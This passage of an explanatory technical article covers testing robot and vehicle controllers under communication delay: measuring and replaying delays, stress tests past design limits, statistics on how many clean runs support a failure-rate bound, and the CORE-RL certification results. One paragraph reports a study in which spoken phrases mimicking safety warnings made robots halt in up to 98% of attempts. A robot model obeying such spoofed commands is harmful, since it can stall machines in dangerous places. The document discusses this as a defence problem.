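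The method also depends on trustworthy clocks and senders. If an attacker can change the receiver's clock, old messages may look new. A hijacked vehicle can sign harmful messages with its own valid key. Signatures also do not prevent an attacker from manipulating the light that reaches a camera.

### Attacks on the fallback

A local fallback can protect against all these attacks if it has its own sensors, computing time and access to the motors. A second system by Nesti and colleagues, a wheeled robot, has a protected side that controls the laser scanner and motors and has no internet connection. The neural network, camera and wireless link are on the other side, so an attacker who takes over that side can't block the fallback.

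However, an attacker may want to trigger the fallback. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe a study in which short spoken phrases that sounded like safety warnings made robots stop in up to 98% of attempts, without slowing their computation. If stopping is safe, the attack only interrupts the robot's work. But a car that stops in a fast lane or a drone that cuts its motors is in danger, so these machines need a fallback that can keep them driving or flying until they reach a safe place.

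## How can a controller's safety under delay be tested?

A shield, filter or fallback can fail if the real delays differ from the ones its designer assumed. To test for this, engineers can measure the delays on the machine, replay them in a simulator, lengthen them beyond the design's limit, and count how often the controller breaks a safety requirement.

### Measuring on the real machine

Engineers measure how much delay each stage adds by recording a time stamp at every stage, from the sensor to the motor. If the stages run on different devices, engineers must first synchronize the devices' clocks. Couto and colleagues did this for the camera, the controller and the desktop computer they used with their miniature car. They exchanged messages between the devices, relied on the exchanges with the shortest round trips, and corrected for the clocks' drift. This left an uncertainty of 0.6 ms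 for the camera and 1.9 ms for the controller.

A check in which the camera filmed a clock on a screen gave a delay of 65 ms from camera to computer, about 37 ms more than the time stamps gave. The difference includes the screen's own delay, but also the camera's exposure and readout time, which time stamps alone can miss.

Many robots use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a framework that passes messages between programs. *ros2probe* (2026) names several tools for timing it, including ros2_tracing, which records when programs handle messages. CARET uses these records to calculate the delay along a whole chain of programs. Both tools focus on what happens inside the programs, so engineers need another tool to find messages that the network lost or resent.

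Delays should be measured while the machine is doing its normal work, with every program running and the computer at its working temperature. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes an experiment in which ROS 2 and an older framework, OROCOS, had similar message delays on a computer without extra load. Under load, however, OROCOS had large spikes and the delays in ROS 2 grew steadily.

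### Replaying the delays

Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, recommend publishing the full distribution of delays, along with the hardware and the rate of each control loop. Replaying the delays also requires knowing their order, because the distribution does not show whether late packets came in bursts.

Wikman and colleagues therefore fed their 100,000 recorded Wi-Fi delays into the simulator in the original order. On the library network, one packet in a hundred took longer than the 16-step maximum assumed for the padded controllers, so the replay also tested how these controllers handled delays beyond that limit. However, the researchers did not count violations.

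Couto and colleagues also tested their driving network in simulation, with constant delays instead of the recorded ones. They delayed only the camera images, although the longest delays on the real car occurred on the command link. They acknowledge both simplifications.

Their results also show why a test needs varied routes. On a route with two turns in quick succession, the car's average distance from its intended path grew from 2.5 cm to 11–12 cm at delays above 150 ms. On the other three routes it stayed below 10 cm.

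### Going past the limit

A recording contains only the delays that occurred, so engineers also need to create longer ones. They can stretch the recorded bursts of delay, join several together or cut off commands for a while. The timing matters because a cutoff that begins just as an obstacle appears reveals more than one on an empty road.

*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes such a test for a simulated racing car. As the car, travelling at 270 km/h, begins to overtake another at 220 km/h, it loses its satellite positioning and optical sensors, and its motion-sensor data and laser-based position estimate arrive 100 ms late. The car oscillates slightly but completes the manoeuvre and stops safely. A harsher version delays the position estimate by 500 ms, during which the car travels 37.5 m. Engineers can find the limit for this scenario by raising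 the severity until the car crashes. Because the fault combines delay with lost sensors, the limit does not apply to delay alone.

A test of delay should also keep the decision rate constant, which Weng and Yun did not do at their longer delays. Maghsoumi and Fallah list a lower control rate as a separate stress test.

### Counting violations separately

A high reward or success rate can hide violations. Weng and Yun tested a network that switches to sharper images near traffic lights. With delays of 50 to 100 ms, it completed every route without a collision but ran 15 red lights. The version that always used coarse images ran 42.

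A test should count violations of each safety requirement separately. It also helps to record how serious each violation was, how long it lasted and which delays preceded it. A robot coming 1 cm too close after a 400 ms blackout calls for a different remedy than a collision under ordinary delays.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability that N runs are all clean is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability is 5%:

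(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 runs would all be clean at most 5% of the time.

Small tests establish much less. Couto and colleagues drove their car in twelve sessions without a collision, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 22% per session. Wikman and colleagues used ten runs for each evaluation. Even ten runs without a fall would have been compatible with a fall rate of up to 26% per run.

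The required number of runs grows if violations occur. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 runs with one violation, instead of 3,000 with none. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a looser target, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, which takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred.

A controller must also be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true violation rate is 1 in 3,000 runs, it will complete 3,000 runs without one only 37% of the time. At 1 in 30,000, it will do so 90% of the time.

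The length of a run also matters. If each run lasts a minute, a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 runs still allows a violation about every 17 hours of operation. Testing can reveal that a controller breaks a hard safety requirement, but no number of clean runs can prove that it never will.

Engineers should fix the number of runs in advance. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only while early results still leave a chance of passing, but this weakens the stated confidence unless the calculation accounts for the added runs. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of runs has a 10% chance of passing a test of 45 runs with no failures allowed. If engineers respond to a single failure by extending the test to 77 runs, the policy's chance of passing rises to 14.5%. If they modify the policy after a violation, the earlier clean runs no longer count, because a different policy produced them.

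Injecting delays deliberately can make the test more efficient. If 3,000 runs each contain an injected blackout and none ends in a violation, the probability of a violation during a blackout is below 1 in 1,000. If measurements show that blackouts occur once every 10 hours, they should cause less than one violation per 10,000 hours. Observing 3,000 natural blackouts would have taken 30,000 hours. The calculation assumes that injected blackouts resemble real ones and that real blackouts are not more common in dangerous situations.

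### When runs are not independent

In the 3/N rule, N is the number of independent runs. GS and colleagues ensure independence by drawing a new starting state and new disturbances for every episode. Independence is harder to ensure when the delays are replayed from a recording. If a run lasts 1,000 control steps, a recording of 100,000 delays contains only 100 separate stretches, so 3,000 runs would use each stretch 30 times.

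If the delays alone decided whether a run ended in a violation, repeating a stretch would add no information. The 3,000 runs would then be worth only 100, and the upper limit would be 3% instead of 0.1%. In practice, the starting state and the surroundings also affect the outcome. A common approximation for the number of independent runs is

N_eff = N/(1 + (m − 1)·r),

where m is the number of runs per stretch and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs that share a stretch. With m = 30 and r = 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 770, and the upper limit is 0.4%.

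The 100 stretches are not fully independent either, because they come from the same 13 minutes on one network. On the miniature car's network, the 95th percentile of the total delay was 119 ms in one set of measurements but about 80 ms in three sessions held minutes apart. Recording at other times and places therefore adds more information than replaying the same recording with new starting states.

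The same problem arises when tests reuse routes, obstacles and weather. A thousand runs at one intersection can show that the controller handles that intersection, but they provide little evidence about how it handles others.

### A test with 10,000 episodes per setting

GS and colleagues developed CORE-RL to help buyers decide whether to accept a policy from a supplier who does not reveal how it works. One of their tests used a simulated car that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The car's commands took effect after a delay of 0, 1, 2 or 5 steps. An episode counted as a failure if the car did not complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeded 100.

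The experiment tested four policies, one trained with each of PPO, TRPO and their Lagrangian versions. PPO and TRPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms that maximise reward. The Lagrangian versions also train the policy to keep its average safety cost within a budget. The table shows the results without added noise, from 10,000 episodes per setting.

| Policy | Share of episodes | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
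|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Over the cost budget | 19.5% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| TRPO | Over the cost budget | 19.7% | 17.8% | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Over the cost budget | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Any failure | 13.7% | 17.6% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Over the cost budget | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Any failure | 4.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.2% |

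PPO and TRPO went over the budget in fewer episodes as the delay grew, and with this many episodes the drop is far too large to be chance. Both policies completed their task in all of these episodes. PPO-Lagrangian failed more often with a delay, but only because it completed its task less often. Its share of episodes over the budget was the same with a 5-step delay as with no delay.

One possible explanation is that a delayed car makes less progress and so meets fewer hazards, but the experiment did not test this. TRPO-Lagrangian's average reward did fall by a fifth as the delay rose from 0 to 5 steps. But its average cost barely changed, from 28.9 to 28.5, so the explanation is uncertain even for that policy.

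A disturbance can reduce violations by stopping a robot from doing its job. GS and colleagues also tested a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, though with noise rather than delay. When they added 5% noise to the PPO policy's observations, the share of episodes over the cost budget fell from 97.5% to zero, but the share in which the robot failed its task rose from 16% to 86%. The robot probably stayed within the budget because it could hardly walk and so rarely moved too fast. Counting both kinds of failure, as CORE-RL does, prevents such a policy from passing as safe.

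To pass certification, a policy's upper limit on the failure rate had to be at most 5%. TRPO-Lagrangian failed without delay, with an upper limit of 5.13%, and passed with a delay of 5 steps, with an upper limit of 4.70%. The difference between the measured failure rates, 4.6% and 4.2%, is small enough to be chance, so this result does not mean that delay made an unsafe policy safe. There may be a small real effect, though, because the failure rate was also lower at 5 steps in two further comparisons with noise on the actions.

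Whether the policy passed without delay also depended on how many settings the team tested. They wanted 90% confidence in all 12 combinations of delay and noise at once, which requires about 99% confidence in each. If they had tested only the setting without delay, at 90% confidence, the upper limit would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. GS and colleagues describe this policy as unreliable under delay, but their results list it as passing in seven of the nine settings with a delay.

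If each step inside a hazard costs 1, the car can spend 100 steps there and still meet a cost budget of 100, so the budget is not a hard safety requirement. The result also depends heavily on the budget chosen. In a separate test of TRPO-Lagrangian with small disturbances and no delay, lowering the budget from 100 to 25 raised the average upper limit on the failure rate from about 5% to 46%.

The team trained only one policy per algorithm, so the results apply to four particular policies. Running 10,000 episodes measures each policy precisely but does not show whether another policy trained with the same algorithm would respond to delay the same way.

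### What a simulation cannot show

The upper limit from a simulated test applies to the real machine only if the simulator reproduces the machine's motion, surroundings and delays well enough. Running more episodes does not reduce errors in how the simulator models these.

Maghsoumi and Fallah describe a recurring problem in autonomous racing that they call a performance flip, where the controller that ranks first in simulation does worse than the others on the real car. During training, a controller can learn to rely on conditions that exist only in the simulator, such as unrealistically smooth motion or perfect sensors. A simulated comparison of two controllers under delay therefore needs to be confirmed on hardware.

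Replayed delays also do not change with what the controller does. Wikman and colleagues assume for simplicity that delays do not depend on the content of the messages. On a real machine, a controller that sends more data can slow its own network, and a crowded scene can cause perception delays that are missing from a recording made in an empty corridor.

Testing on the real machine avoids these errors but is slow. Three thousand one-minute runs take 50 hours, plus the time to reset the machine after each run. Testing this way is impractical when the accident rate must be very low. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a target for automated cars of fewer than one fatal accident per billion hours. Showing that a car meets this target would take 3 billion hours of driving without a fatal accident, which is about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night.

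Hardware tests are more useful for checking the simulator. Engineers can inject the same delays into the simulator and the hardware, at low speed and with soft obstacles, and compare how far the machine overshoots and how close it comes to its limits. Every run provides these measurements, so a few dozen runs can reveal a faulty simulation long before the first violation.
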